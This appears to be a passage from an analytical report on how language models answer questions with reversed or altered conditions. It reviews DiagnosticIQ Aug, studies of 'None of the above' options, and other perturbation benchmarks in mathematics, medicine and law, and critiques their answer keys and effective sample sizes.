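A rule with several conditions stops applying as soon as one of them fails, so reversing every comparison isn't the same as negating the rule. Reversing all the comparisons describes one particular new state of the equipment and keeps every equality and every condition such as "running" or "not reporting". These unchanged conditions sometimes contain the main clue. For example, inverting a question about a pump leaves in place the condition that the motor drive's output equals its daily average. An engineer commented that the underlying rule looks for a drive that should be changing speed but isn't.

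Inversion also causes a problem for elimination questions, which ask what does *not* fit the equipment's readings. Their right answer didn't fit before the inversion, and in most cases it still won't fit afterwards. "None of the above" would then mean that every listed cause fits, the opposite of what the inversion was supposed to achieve. In the published description, the procedure applies to every rule, and there is no mention of whether the team left elimination questions out.

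If elimination questions make up their usual 22.6% of the test, their effect is substantial but limited. Suppose Opus kept its original answer on 78.9% of them, which was its accuracy on elimination questions in the basic version. Those answers would account for 17.8 of its 63.4 points, and it would have kept its original answer on 59% of the selection questions, compared with 63% overall.

De Silva and colleagues manually checked the validity of the inverted questions, but they devote only one sentence to the check. They don't report who checked the questions, how many they examined, what would have counted as a failure, or how many questions they dropped. Most of these objections would be resolved if the engineers who wrote the rules did the checking and could discard questions like the chiller one, but none would be if someone only looked quickly at whether the signs had flipped correctly.

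Faulty scoring could explain the whole result only if the original answer remained right on at least 63.4% of the questions, the share on which Opus gave it. That seems too high. If the original answer remained right on a quarter of the questions, and Opus gave it on all of those, Opus would still have given it on 51% of the rest, where it is wrong. Faulty scoring could therefore account for a good part of the result, but probably not all of it.

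### How often do models choose "None of the above" anyway?

Another problem would remain even with a perfect answer key, because language models often fail to choose "None of the above" when it is right, including on ordinary questions with unchanged conditions.

Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU questions that had passed their screen. They ran each question in three versions: unchanged, with "None of the above" replacing the right answer, and with "None of the above" replacing a wrong answer. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the unchanged questions, 67.4% when "None of the above" was wrong, and 35.0% when it was right.

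Every model lost accuracy when "None of the above" was the correct answer. DeepSeek-V3 went from 90.8% to 65.7%, Gemini 2.0 Flash from 93.4% to 59.2%, and Claude 3 Haiku from 80.2% to 20.6%. The question text stayed the same, so these models lost between a quarter and three-quarters of their accuracy without any conditions being inverted.

In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) kept only questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, which reduced the chance that it had guessed the original answers. They then replaced the right answer with "None of the above". GPT-4o chose that option about 60% of the time, or 68% when the prompt included worked examples. Llama 3 8B chose it about 20% of the time.

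Wang and colleagues also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right answers to general-knowledge questions but rejected only 42% of the wrong ones, even though it had never picked a wrong one when shown all the options together. Based on results like these, they propose that models choose the least incorrect option on a list and may treat several options as correct to some degree.

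The models in that study are long out of date, but the hypothesis is still relevant to DiagnosticIQ Aug. A model that ranks the listed causes would keep choosing the oil heater as long as the heater ranked above clogged filters, even if the model took full account of the reversed power reading and lowered its estimate for the heater. Only a model that also required its answer to meet some minimum standard would switch to "None of the above".

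The loss depends heavily on the kind of question. Tam and colleagues found a loss of 18% in college mathematics and 66% in business ethics. They suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem first and then check whether it is listed, whereas a business ethics question requires weighing the options against one another. Questions about the most likely cause of a fault are closer to the second type, so models are probably especially poor at rejecting the whole list on them.

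People also have trouble when "None of the above" is the right answer. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which this lowered students' average score from 61.4% to 41.8%. The students lost about a third of their score, while the 28 models lost just over half. The questions were different, so this comparison is only rough.

### Stronger models and other wordings

In medical tests that include a more recent model, Guo and colleagues also replaced the right answer with "None of the above" and told models to choose it after ruling out every other option. On difficult real cases with three distractors, GPT-5.2 chose it about 50% of the time and GPT-4o about 30%. Otherwise they chose a wrong diagnosis or treatment. All four Gemma 3 models and three of the four Qwen 2.5 models chose "None of the above" less often than they would have by guessing at random.

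Guo and colleagues call the gap between a model's accuracy and its rate of choosing "None of the above" the humility deficit, and report that it tends to widen as models get larger. This is partly arithmetic, because a small model that gets 25% of the ordinary questions right can't have a gap of more than 25 points, while a model that gets 80% right can. They also state that GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate of all the models, which contradicts their own figures for GPT-4o and the models that did worse than chance.

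The medical cases may have the best-answer problem too. The model has to choose what to do next, and the second-best step may be sensible once the best one is gone. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine how close the distractors were in meaning to the right answer. Some of the answers counted as GPT-5.2's errors may therefore be defensible, like some of the original answers in DiagnosticIQ Aug.

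The wording of the escape option also affects the results. When Guo and colleagues replaced "None of the above" with "I don't know", GPT-5.2's rate on the real cases fell from about 50% to 25%, and with "I need assistance" it fell to 20%. In a similar comparison by Tam and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 32% of the time with "None of the above" and 13% with "Answer not found". DiagnosticIQ Aug uses only one wording. A more natural option for a maintenance question, such as "The equipment is operating normally", might produce quite different figures.

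Giving models both "None of the above" and "I don't know" as options did little to prevent wrong answers. Guo and colleagues told models to choose the first if they could confidently rule out the listed answers and the second if they were unsure. On the real cases, the 17 models on average chose a wrong answer 71% of the time and "I don't know" 5% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases.

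Averages over a whole test understate the problem, because "None of the above" is usually right on only some of the questions. Elhady and colleagues replaced a randomly chosen option with "None of the above" in each eligible question from seven existing tests. The 18 open models they tested lost 12.1 points on average, with losses ranging from 7 to 20 points. With four options, this replacement removes the right answer only a quarter of the time. The loss on those questions must have been much larger than 12 points, unless the new option lowered accuracy just as much when it was a wrong answer.

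Some models' scores fell much less. When Elhady and colleagues had models reason step by step on a set of knowledge tests, two small models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.0 and 2.5 points, and GPT-4o lost 3.9. In *3LM*, a set of Arabic science and programming tests, Boussaha, AlQadi and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answer with one of several Arabic phrases for "none of the above" in 20% of the school science questions. Large models tuned to follow instructions, such as Qwen 2.5 72B, remained relatively stable. That is encouraging, though a model that failed every altered question could have lost at most about 20 points overall.

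Training can also change the habit without changing what a model knows. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of good and bad answers to questions that included "None of the above". Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was right and stayed at about 63% on ordinary questions, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when the option was wrong. The training seems to have made the model better at recognizing when to choose "None of the above", but also more likely to choose it in general.

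Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether high scores on medical exams reflect reasoning or pattern recognition. They replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers", and accuracy fell by up to 38%, according to Guo and colleagues. The same dispute surrounds DiagnosticIQ Aug, where models fail in a similar way, but the medical test left the patient's details unchanged.

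As far as the published figures show, models in DiagnosticIQ Aug chose "None of the above" on between 15.5% and 24.0% of the questions. That is low even compared with the other tests, but those tests removed the original answer from the options, whereas models in DiagnosticIQ Aug can still choose it. The low rate alone doesn't show whether models overlook the reversed conditions, avoid "None of the above", or are drawn to the best remaining explanation.

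### The control that is missing

A larger experiment could separate them by independently varying whether the conditions are inverted and whether the original answer is on the list. Every list would include "None of the above". Where the researchers removed the original answer, they would replace it with another distractor from an unrelated rule to keep all the lists the same length.

| | Original answer listed | Original answer removed |
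|---|---|---|
| Conditions as written | Original answer is right | "None of the above" is right |
| Conditions inverted | "None of the above" scores as right (DiagnosticIQ Aug) | "None of the above" scores as right |

De Silva and colleagues reported results for only the lower left cell. Tam and colleagues reported the top row for general-knowledge questions, with average accuracies of 67.4% and 35.0%. Nobody has published all four cells for the same maintenance questions.

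The upper right cell would measure how readily a model rejects a list of options in general. If Opus chose "None of the above" on only 20% of those questions, its 20.7% in DiagnosticIQ Aug would be about what we would expect from a model that rarely uses the option, and we would learn little from it about how Opus handles conditions. If Opus chose it on 70% of them, a general tendency to avoid the option could not explain the low rate after inversion.

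Comparing the two cells on the left would isolate the effect of the inversion. If a model chose the original answer equally often in both, the direction of the comparisons would have had no overall effect on its choice. If it chose the original answer much less often after inversion but moved to other listed causes, it would have responded to the conditions but still avoided "None of the above". Under the present scoring, that model fails completely. The change in the original answer's share is the most useful single number here because it doesn't require "None of the above" to be the right answer.

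The bottom row would show how much the presence of the original answer matters. If a model chose "None of the above" often when that answer was missing but rarely when it was listed, the familiar answer would be drawing it away from an option it otherwise uses. If it rarely chose "None of the above" in either case, the likelier explanations would be a general tendency to avoid that option or distractors that became plausible once the conditions were inverted. The two cells on the right would help to distinguish these explanations, since neither lists the original answer and only one has inverted conditions.

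Even having all four cells wouldn't correct errors in the answer key. A model that correctly kept the oil heater as its answer for a stopped chiller drawing 2 kW would give the same answer as one that failed to account for the change. To rule this out, engineers would have to answer the inverted questions without knowing the intended answers. The comparison could then include only questions on which they agreed that the original cause no longer fits.

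### What the published answers support without it

The basic version is a rough substitute for the upper left cell, since it has the original conditions and lists the original answer but lacks "None of the above". The share of original answers was lower on DiagnosticIQ Aug than on the basic version, by 14 points for Opus and by 11 for each of the Mistral models. Some of that drop probably comes from the added option alone. In the experiment by Tam and colleagues, models lost 6 points on average when "None of the above" was a distractor, although there it replaced another option instead of lengthening the list. The inversion itself may therefore have changed very few answers.

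Inverting the conditions also hardly changed how often the models chose the original cause relative to the other listed causes. On the basic version, Opus gave the original answer 3.5 times as often as all other responses combined. After the inversion, it gave that answer 4.0 times as often as the other listed causes. The ratio went from 1.6 to 1.5 for Mistral Medium and from 1.5 to 1.4 for Mistral Small.

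Luce's choice rule assumes that adding an option leaves the ratios between the probabilities of choosing the existing options unchanged. Under this rule, if the conditions had not been inverted and "None of the above" had taken the same share of answers as in DiagnosticIQ Aug, Opus would have given the original answer on 61.6% of the questions, Mistral Medium on 51.9% and Mistral Small on 50.1%. With inverted conditions, they actually gave it on 63.4%, 50.2% and 48.8%.

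The published totals therefore look almost exactly as they would if the models had received the original questions with one extra option. De Silva and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it supports their interpretation better than the 63.4% figure does, because it doesn't depend on which answer counts as right.

This still isn't proof, because language models don't follow Luce's rule closely and the comparison treats the basic version and DiagnosticIQ Aug as the same set of questions. Some responses on the basic version also listed several options, which the two tests may have counted differently. More importantly, totals can hide what happens on individual questions. Opus may have chosen "None of the above" mainly where the inversion really removed the fault, as with the air conditioner, and kept the original answer mainly where it still made sense, as with the chiller. That would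 be good diagnosis and could produce the same totals. A breakdown by question would show whether its 20.7% came from the right questions.

The evidence so far supports only the claim that, across a large set of maintenance questions, three models mostly gave the same cause after the comparisons were reversed, and that the reversal had little visible effect on how they ranked the listed causes. It doesn't show that 63.4% is an error rate or that Opus is more prone to the problem than the Mistral models, and it doesn't settle whether the models are pattern-matching. Tests in which the changed condition leads to a different, definite answer on the list avoid much of the trouble with "None of the above", and researchers have built several of them in other fields.

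## Do models keep the original answer in other tests that change a condition?

In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which test builders make small edits to their questions that usually change the right answer. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023) altered whole tasks, for example by asking models to add in base 9 instead of base 10. The models did worse on the altered tasks, though often better than chance.

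A model can get the changed question wrong without repeating the original answer. If it misreads the problem or makes an arithmetic error, it usually gives some other wrong answer. The most useful tests therefore count how often models repeat the original answer, as well as how often they are wrong.

### Mathematics problems run backwards

In *REVERSEMATH*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed existing problems by swapping the answer with one of the givens. For example, if the original problem is to find the total cost of three pens at $4 each, the reversed problem is to find how many $4 pens can be bought for $12.

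A program hides one number in the original problem and adds the original answer as a known fact. Gemini 3 Flash then rewrites the result as a naturally worded question about the hidden number. As a check, the same model solves the new question. The team keeps the question only if it has a single solution, that solution matches the hidden number, and the text doesn't reveal the number.

They ran 20 open models on reversed problems from six existing sets and collected ten answers per problem. The table shows accuracy averaged over the models. The last column, calculated for this report, is the published rate of original answers divided by the error rate.

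| Source of the problems | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reversed | Original answer, share of all answers | Original answer, share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems, 2021) | 80% | 77% | 1.4% | 6% |
| MATH-500 (competitions, 2021) | 56% | 56% | 2.9% | 7% |
| MGSM (school problems in 11 languages, 2022) | 62% | 61% | 1.8% | 5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition) | 21% | 18% | 1.1% | 1% |
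| AIME 2025 (competition) | 14% | 23% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| AgentCoMa (mathematics and common sense, 2026) | 44% | 39% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Reversal changed which problems the models could solve, but it didn't make the problems consistently harder. On MATH-500, 13.5% of results went from right to wrong and about 16% went from wrong to right, so the average changed little.

Zhao and colleagues call a return to the original answer "answer anchoring". It was rare on every set, but more common on the older ones. They suggest memorization as a reason, since older problems have had more time to enter training data. They call this evidence suggestive because they couldn't inspect most models' training data.

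The age pattern has other possible explanations. The two AIME sets contributed only 28 problems each. Their rates correspond to about 60 and 20 answers out of 5,600, so one or two awkward problems could account for the difference. School problems also tend to have small whole-number answers, which a wrong calculation can produce by chance more easily than an AIME answer between 0 and 999.

The reversed question states the original answer, so a model can copy it without having seen the original problem. The results by language fit copying at least as well as memory. Among MGSM problems that models solved in the original form but not in reverse, models gave the original answer in 3.7% of cases in Swahili, 2.7% in Telugu and 1.7% in English. If they were recalling memorized answers, the rate should be highest in English, the language with the most training text.

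GSM-Symbolic, an earlier test that changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems but still asks for the same quantity, provides a baseline. Models gave the original answer 1.8% of the time on this test, slightly more often than on the reversed GSM8K problems. Reversal produced a higher rate, 5.7%, only in a cruder version without the rewriting step, so Zhao and colleagues' claim that reversal makes models more likely to give the original answer holds only for that version. It leaves the original question in the prompt next to the new one, so some models may have answered the original question instead.

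In the team's worked example, the original answer was 20 and the right answer to the reversed problem was −1. The model calculated 100 − 101 = −1, rejected −1 because a number of feet can't be negative, and then wrote that 100 − |−1| = 20. That expression equals 99. Nothing in the calculation leads to 20, so the model seems to have chosen the number first and then added a step to reach it. But a negative number of feet is a strange answer, so it was reasonable to question it, and the model may have used 20 because it was the one plausible figure in the question.

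### Familiar problems that need a new method

For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 mathematically trained annotators edit 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. The original method of solution still works after the simple edit but not after the hard edit, which changes about as little text. Both edits change the answer, and a second annotator checked each one.

OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94% on the original problems, 95% after simple edits and 78% after hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67%, 62% and 39%, respectively. The small effect of simple edits suggests that these models hadn't just memorized the answers. The hard edits lowered scores much more, but they also made the problems more difficult, so the drop alone doesn't show that the models kept using the old method.

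Huang and colleagues counted how often a model's final answer matched the original answer. For 15 of the 18 models, these matches made up less than 10% of the errors on hard edits. The exceptions were o1-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were among the strongest models tested. Stronger models make fewer mistakes of other kinds, so these matches make up a larger share of their errors.

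One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. The second presenter therefore has to be in the middle seat, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced this to the original condition and answered 1/12. In 20 repeated attempts, it was right half the time and only 30% of its mistakes followed this pattern, so a single transcript can make an occasional error look consistent.

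The team read 20 wrong solutions each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude's (25%) to memorized methods or assumptions. The percentages are rough because the samples are small.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest losses. Its Chinese test, RoR-Bench, uses children's puzzles and brain teasers found online. In one problem, two cars 300 km apart drive toward each other, and the solver has to say when they meet. In the modified version, they drive away from each other and never meet. Across 158 pairs of text problems, o1's accuracy fell from 86% on the original problems to 30% on the modified ones, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 86% to 23%. The average loss was 52 points.

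A model might treat such a change as a typo and solve what it takes to be the intended problem. To test this, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were correct and should be read literally. This raised o1's score on modified problems to 41%, but the average loss shrank only to 47 points. Some models also read the problems too literally. Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%, apparently because it began to quibble about definitions.

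The modified set includes 32 text problems with no solution, which are difficult in a similar way to "None of the above" questions. No model in the main results solved more than 14% of them without extra help. These problems don't explain the overall result, because without them o1 would have scored about 34% and DeepSeek-R1 about 28%.

The drop is larger because Yan and colleagues chose original problems that leading models could already solve. They scored answers only as right or wrong, so "recitation" is their interpretation of the errors rather than something they counted. The models date from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

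### Conclusions that new facts should overturn

Every problem in *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) consists of invented words, so memorized puzzles can't explain the results. In a simplified version, a model is told that kitylus normally glow and that Bim is a kitylu, and it has to say whether Bim glows. A later message says that Bim belongs to a kind that doesn't glow, so the answer should change from yes to no. After every message, a program uses a formal theory of this kind of reasoning to work out the right answer.

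The main set has 900 conversations. Some use chains of default rules, which hold unless there is an exception. Others use inheritance, in which members of a group have its properties unless something blocks them. For turns right after a model answered yes, the team compared its accuracy when new facts supported the conclusion with its accuracy when they defeated it. A model that never revised a yes would score 100% on the supporting facts and 0% on the defeating ones, a gap of 100 points.

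| Model | Gap, default rules | Gap, inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 points | 25 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 1 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |

On default rules, GPT-5.1 answered correctly after only 3.5% of the defeating facts. Sadhu and colleagues call the gap confirmation bias, the human tendency to accept evidence for existing beliefs and resist evidence against them. A preference for answering yes would produce the same gap. That preference can't fully explain GPT-5.1's results, because its gap was much smaller on inheritance. But the measure doesn't separate a preference for yes from confirmation bias.

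In the default-rule conversations, the models also had to say whether each new fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly labeled 95% of the defeating facts as weakening but gave the right yes-or-no answer after only 20% of them, so most of its wrong answers apparently did not come from misjudging the new fact's effect.

The order of the two questions strongly affected the results. Normally a model first says whether the conclusion holds and then labels the new fact. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy in labeling defeating facts fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80% to 41%. A mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 showed no gap in the normal order but a 26-point gap in the reverse order. Most models also revised their conclusions less well in the reverse order. The models seem to have worked out a fact's effect partly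 by first answering whether the conclusion held, so a correct label isn't good evidence that a model separately understood the effect and then ignored it.

A model that fails to revise its answer on one turn may still revise it later. In default-rule conversations where the right answer changed, GPT-5.1 kept its initial answer 43% of the time and Qwen3-32B 48%, but GPT-5-mini only 2%. That initial answer was one the model itself had given earlier in the same conversation, unlike the original answer in DiagnosticIQ Aug or the mathematics tests.

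### Rules in medicine, law and company policy

Of these tests, MedPIC-Bench most resembles a test of maintenance rules. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions from published drug-safety guidelines, then changed a patient's details so that a rule started or stopped applying. Experts reviewed every question and discarded pairs that didn't produce a valid contrast.

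The 28 models averaged 57.7% when the right answer required applying a rule and 37.1% when the rule no longer applied. In the second case, the right answer can be "None of the above", and models may avoid that option, so the earlier objection still partly applies. It is less serious here than in DiagnosticIQ Aug because the answer key was reviewed.

One rule is to reduce the dose of the painkiller tramadol in older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 mL/min. A 73-year-old patient has a value of 52, and the model must pick the drug that needs a lower dose because of his kidneys. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, first gave the correct answer, "None of the above", but then switched to tramadol, citing the general risk that it builds up in patients with weak kidneys. The model that changed its answer from −1 to 20 also abandoned a correct answer.

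Models often kept the original answer after a rule had stopped applying. Among their wrong answers to these questions, 69.8% kept the same medication, even though 85.6% of the explanations mentioned the changed detail. Answers that kept the same medication made up about 44% of all answers to such questions. This is the closest parallel to the DiagnosticIQ result in a different field. It suggests that models often detect a changed condition but don't use it to choose their answer.

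Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, scoring 77.9% when a rule stopped applying and 74.6% when one applied. On the inverted maintenance questions, it chose "None of the above" at most 24% of the time. The two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, and Hou and colleagues don't report how often "None of the above" was right. But the medical result makes it less likely that Gemini's low rate on maintenance questions reflects a general inability to stop applying a rule. Doubtful answer keys or less familiar rules could be responsible.

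In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took cases in which two diseases were almost equally likely and replaced the findings that pointed to one with findings that pointed to the other. The right diagnosis therefore changes to another specific disease, and they never use "None of the above". Their main measure is how often a model that diagnosed the original case correctly gives the same diagnosis after the change, which is exactly the measure needed to answer the question about DiagnosticIQ. Physicians reviewed 1,500 of the 5,383 pairs and judged 96.1% valid.

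The team tested 17 models and reports that even leading ones often kept the original diagnosis. In over a third of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the decisive symptoms. In the rest, it mentioned them but either analyzed them too little or explained them away. GPT-5 was also one of the three models that vetted the cases, and a case stayed in the test only if at least two of them agreed that it now pointed to the new disease. Models of this class can thus often recognize the change when checking a diagnosis, even if they miss it when making one.

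In law, the right answer after a change is harder to establish, because no court has ruled under an invented statute. *LawShift*, by Han, Yang and colleagues, avoids this problem by comparing a model's predicted judgments before and after 31 types of revision, each with a logical consequence for the outcome. The five models tested were reliable when a revision should not have affected the judgment, but struggled when it should have changed it. A model that ignored revisions would show the same pattern. The language models adapted better when a revision changed only the punishment.

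Tests based on real amendments to the law give less dramatic results. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) audited three assistants on contract-law cases. GPT-5.2 got all 20 cases on established principles right, but only seven of ten on recent changes, mainly India's 2018 amendment to its law on specific relief. The errors tended to follow the older law. Ten cases are too few to measure an error rate. *NitiBench+* (2026) gave 13 models either the Thai law in force at the time of a case or the current text. Where the relevant sections had been amended, the models agreed with the court 59.2% of the time with the law then in force and 57.6% with the current text. The difference may be small because the models made little use of the text, but many amendments also leave the verdict unchanged.

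Answers about company policies are easier to score because a program can apply the policies. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) uses pairs of situations in which changing one condition, such as whether a threshold is crossed, changes the correct action. Before special training, a small encoder model got both situations right in only 30% of pairs.

### How far the tests can be compared

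The table lists the tests with the most detailed results. The last column uses a different base for each study, so its figures can't be ranked against each other.

| Study | How certain is the new answer? | Could a model have seen the original? | How often the original answer came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Known in advance, then checked by a model | Yes, the problems are public | 0.2–2.9% of answers |
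| Huang and colleagues | Checked by a second annotator | Yes, the problems are public | Under 10% of errors for 15 of 18 models |
| Yan and colleagues | Checked by at least one moderator | Yes, the puzzles come from the internet | Not counted |
| Sadhu and colleagues | Follows from a formal theory | No, the words are invented | 2–48% of default-rule conversations, depending on the model |
| Hou and colleagues | Reviewed by experts, but can be "None of the above" | The guidelines, yes; the patient cases are new | About 44% of answers after a rule stops applying |

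Models give the original answer far more often in the last two studies than in the mathematics tests, partly because of the format. A wrong answer in mathematics can be any number, but a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, and one of them is the original answer. The mathematics results therefore don't contradict the high rates in DiagnosticIQ Aug, but they do show that models that fail a changed problem usually don't repeat its old solution.

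The invented words in DERELAB show that the effect doesn't require exposure in training either. A model can start to favor an answer within a single conversation.

None of these five studies reports human scores on the same questions. Experts checked many of the answers, but checking an answer is easier than answering without knowing what the question is meant to test. People fall for altered brain teasers too, and Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that human judgments might differ from their formal theory. It is therefore unclear how much of the failure is specific to language models.

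### Do reasoning models do better?

The clearest evidence comes from DERELAB, which tested Qwen3-32B with and without extended thinking. Thinking cut the model's gap from 67 points to 1 on default rules and from 30 to 7 on inheritance. The share of default-rule conversations in which it kept its initial answer fell from 48% to 3%. But reasoning does not guarantee a small gap, since GPT-5-mini, the other reasoning model in that test, had a gap of 67 points on default rules.

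Thinking made almost no difference on the modified puzzles in RoR-Bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27% without thinking and 25% with it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 21% without and 24% with. In MATH-Perturb, however, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 21 points on hard edits, while the thinking version lost 14.

The results on reversed mathematics problems suggest that reasoning models are more fragile. DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, fell from 57% to 38% on AIME 2024 and from 75% to 61% on AgentCoMa. However, Zhao and colleagues capped answers at 8,192 tokens for AIME and 4,096 for the other sets, which is short for models that write long chains of reasoning. Qwen3-32B scored 84% on the original GSM8K problems, while a version with an eighth of its parameters scored 92%, which suggests that the limit cut off some of the larger model's answers.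 Some of the losses on reversed problems may therefore come from longer solutions reaching the limit.

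## How far can the answer keys and sample sizes be trusted?

DiagnosticIQ measures accuracy by comparing a model's answers with an answer key, so any error in the key carries over into the score. The precision of the scores depends on how many questions provide separate evidence about a model, which is far fewer than the full 6,690.

### Nine practitioners and 40 questions

De Silva and colleagues gave 40 selection questions to nine engineering practitioners from their research network. Each question had four options, and the participants worked without reference material. They averaged 45.0%, and individual scores ranged from 25.0%, the level expected from guessing, to 67.5%.

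The average doesn't show how sharply results differed between questions. Of the 40 questions, 19 had correct answers from at least six of the nine people, and 12 had none. If all nine people had guessed at random, about three questions would have had no correct answers. The rule authors had labeled all 12 as entry-level.

De Silva and colleagues conclude that the benchmark requires specialist knowledge that people don't pick up by working with the equipment. The team that wrote the rules had 10 to 15 years of experience and professional certifications, whereas nobody on the panel was certified in fault detection. The four panelists who listed chillers or air handling units among the equipment they knew scored 41.9%, lower than the other five, who scored 47.5%.

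With nine people, that difference means little. Experience may also have shown no benefit because some of the keyed answers are debatable. Certified specialists could have tested this by answering without seeing the key. The key would look sound if they scored 90%, but not if they scored 50%. The panel included no certified specialists, and De Silva and colleagues leave such a study to future work. The entry-level label doesn't show that the keyed answers are right, because a question looks easy to someone who already knows its intended answer.

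On average, two panel members chose the same option on 55.4% of the questions, so they agreed with each other more often than with the key. Corrected for chance, agreement within the panel was 0.40 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The same correction gives about 0.27 for agreement with the key.

The published counts imply that a typical pair chose the same wrong option on 18% to 28% of the questions, compared with 13% to 16% if their errors had been random. The shared wrong answers could be common misconceptions or reasonable answers that the key rejects. De Silva and colleagues list the 12 questions that everyone missed, but not which options people chose.

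The best evidence that the answer key is correct comes from the language models' answers to the same 40 questions. The table breaks down the results using the published counts.

| Questions | Nine practitioners | 29 language models |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 that no practitioner got right | 0% | 61% |
| The other 28 | 64% | 54% |

The models did slightly better on the 12 questions that every practitioner got wrong than on the rest. On three of those 12, 26 of the 29 models chose the keyed answer, which would be surprising if the key were arbitrary. But the models' answers aren't independent, because the models learned from much of the same text and may share shortcuts. De Silva and colleagues point out that on the questions the models usually got right, the right answer tends to share vocabulary with the conditions.

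The models did badly on questions whose correct answers were vague, such as "Larger AHU problem" (an AHU is an air handling unit). Only five of the 29 models got the hardest of the 12 questions right. An answer that broad covers many specific faults, so it's not obvious why it should be more correct than a specific fault on the same list.

The marking might also be at fault. A program expanded abbreviations, then compared the text of each person's answer with that of the right answer. If the two differed in a way the program wasn't written to handle, all nine people would score zero on that question whatever they had chosen. This would explain why people who averaged 64% on 28 questions got none of the other 12 right, although excluding those 12 was bound to raise the average. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but it could be checked against the raw answers.

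### How debatable answers could get into the key

The DiagnosticIQ abstract describes the questions as expert-validated. Experts did write the rules and their likely causes, and they refined them over seven years of use in real buildings. That is a better source than most benchmarks have. But these causes are hypotheses for a technician to check, so the answer key records what an expert considered worth checking, which is weaker evidence than a confirmed diagnosis.

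A program then chose the distractors, treating any cause not on the rule's list as wrong. But an expert may have left a cause off the list because it is rare or because another rule covers it, and that cause could still explain the readings.

The program also misses duplicates of an excluded cause when other rules word them differently. For example, "Belts are loose or broken" and "Broken Belt" are separate entries in the pool of causes. If one is the right answer to a question, the other can appear as a distractor, and a model that picks it scores zero.

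The risk is greater in the ten-option version, whose added distractors come from similar rules. Similar conditions often have the same causes, so some of the added "wrong" answers may be right. Part of the drop in models' accuracy with ten options could therefore come from correct answers being marked wrong, but nobody has measured how much.

One published question has a debatable answer key, though not a plainly wrong one. A pump has been running at a steady speed for two hours, but its pressure is more than 4 psi from the target. According to the key, the pressure sensors need calibration, repair or replacement. An expert rated a model's explanation of this answer 2 out of 10 and wrote that the speed control was probably in manual mode or had failed. Neither cause is among the options, but "mis-sized equipment" is, and a pump too small for its job could also run at a steady speed and miss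 its pressure target.

That review was part of a separate study in which five domain experts rated explanations written by Mistral Large for 27 questions. Most ratings were favorable, but chance-corrected agreement between pairs of experts was 0.22 to 0.28. De Silva and colleagues call this moderate, although they describe the panel's 0.40 as only fair. They attribute much of the disagreement to one expert. The ratings suggest that experts differ about what counts as a good diagnosis, but they don't show that the key is wrong, because the experts were rating explanations rather than answers.

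### How many independent questions are there?

Each rule produces about 44 selection questions, which reuse its conditions and its short list of causes with different distractors and wording. A model will probably get most of the questions about the idle chiller right or most of them wrong, depending on whether it knows about oil heaters. The 44 questions therefore provide much less information about a model than the same number from different rules would.

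The intraclass correlation measures how alike the results within a rule are:

ρ = variance between rules / (variance between rules + variance within rules)

It is 0 if questions from the same rule are no more alike than questions from different rules, and 1 if a model always gets a rule's questions either all right or all wrong. With N questions in total and m per rule, the effective sample size is

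N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size equals the number of questions at ρ = 0 and the number of rules at ρ = 1. The denominator in its formula is called the design effect, and a confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect.

De Silva and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.896. With 5,180 selection questions, that gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130, hardly more than the 118 rules. They deserve credit for publishing this calculation, which few benchmark papers do, but the correlation doesn't fit their other figures.

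A model's accuracy varies between rules with an average standard deviation of 0.222, or a variance of 0.049. Chance accounts for about 0.004 of that, leaving 0.045. For answers that are either right or wrong, the total variance at 75% accuracy is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so the correlation is 0.045 / 0.1875 = 0.24.

| | Reported correlation | Recalculated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation | 0.896 | 0.24 |
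| Design effect | about 40 | about 11 |
| Effective sample size | about 130 | about 450 |
| 95% interval at 75% accuracy | ±7.5 points | ±4 points |

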